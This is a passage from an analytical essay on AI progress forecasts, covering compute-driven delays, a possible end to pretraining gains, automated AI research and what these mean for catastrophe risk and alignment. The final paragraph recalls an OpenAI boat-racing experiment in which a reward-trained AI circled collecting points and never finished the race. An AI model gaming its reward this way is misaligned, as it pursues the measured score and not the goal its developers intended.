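The formula could overestimate or underestimate the delays. Whitfill and colleagues assume there is no software intelligence explosion, and they note that their forecast holds only until one begins. If researchers' labour matters as well as compute, and AI supplies a growing share of that labour, the delays shrink. The formula also fits recent history badly. Horizons have grown nearly twice as fast since 2024 as before, with no sign that compute growth doubled too, so something else must have contributed. But if the first reasoning models provided a one-time gain that explains the difference, growth could slow even before compute does.

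This case changes only the timing in the argument about catastrophe. Known methods would still lead to dangerous AI, but researchers would have longer to study each generation of models. The delays in the table are about as long as the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. A shortage of chips might therefore slow development when the companies have not agreed to do so themselves, although they could also respond by using less of their scarce computing power for safety.

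### If pretraining stops helping

In the other case, larger and better pretraining no longer improves models at all, while AI keeps taking over AI research. Something like this has happened before. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, its models' time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 3.6 hours, doubling about every five months. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking were enough to keep progress going.

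They might not be enough a second time. If Ord is right, the cheap increases in reinforcement learning were used up in those years. Ivanov estimates that about half of recent progress in open models did not depend on better text prediction, which gives a rough idea of what would remain without pretraining. Everything else would have to improve 1.9 times as fast (1.3 to 2.9 times across his range) to make up for the loss.

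Automated research might manage that. METR's estimate of AI's current effect at Anthropic, a speed-up of about 1.7 times, is the right size, but it comes from a period when pretraining was improving quickly, so it may not carry over. The company could also move chips from pretraining to experiments, which would ease the compute bottleneck. But one of the most dependable ways of producing a better model would be gone. In the growth model, this would lower r, and since r is probably close to 1, a moderate fall could determine whether the loop speeds up or fades.

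The claim that dangerous AI will come soon would then rest almost entirely on the feedback loop, for which there is much less evidence than for scaling. The claim about known methods would also be weaker, because thousands of AI researchers with spare chips would have strong reason to look for a replacement for pretraining. Byrnes doubts that language models could find one, but says that if they did, his concerns about what came next would be the same.

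If pretraining stopped helping, alignment might suffer most, because companies would rely more on rewards for further gains in ability. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, whom Transformer interviewed, thinks that models pretrained on a vast amount of human writing pick up something close to ordinary human values, which developers can then adjust. He suggests that the world may have "dodged a bullet" by selling such models first. Systems that learn mostly from rewards lack this starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, an AI trained with rewards on a boat-racing game learned to score by circling and collecting points, and never finished the race.
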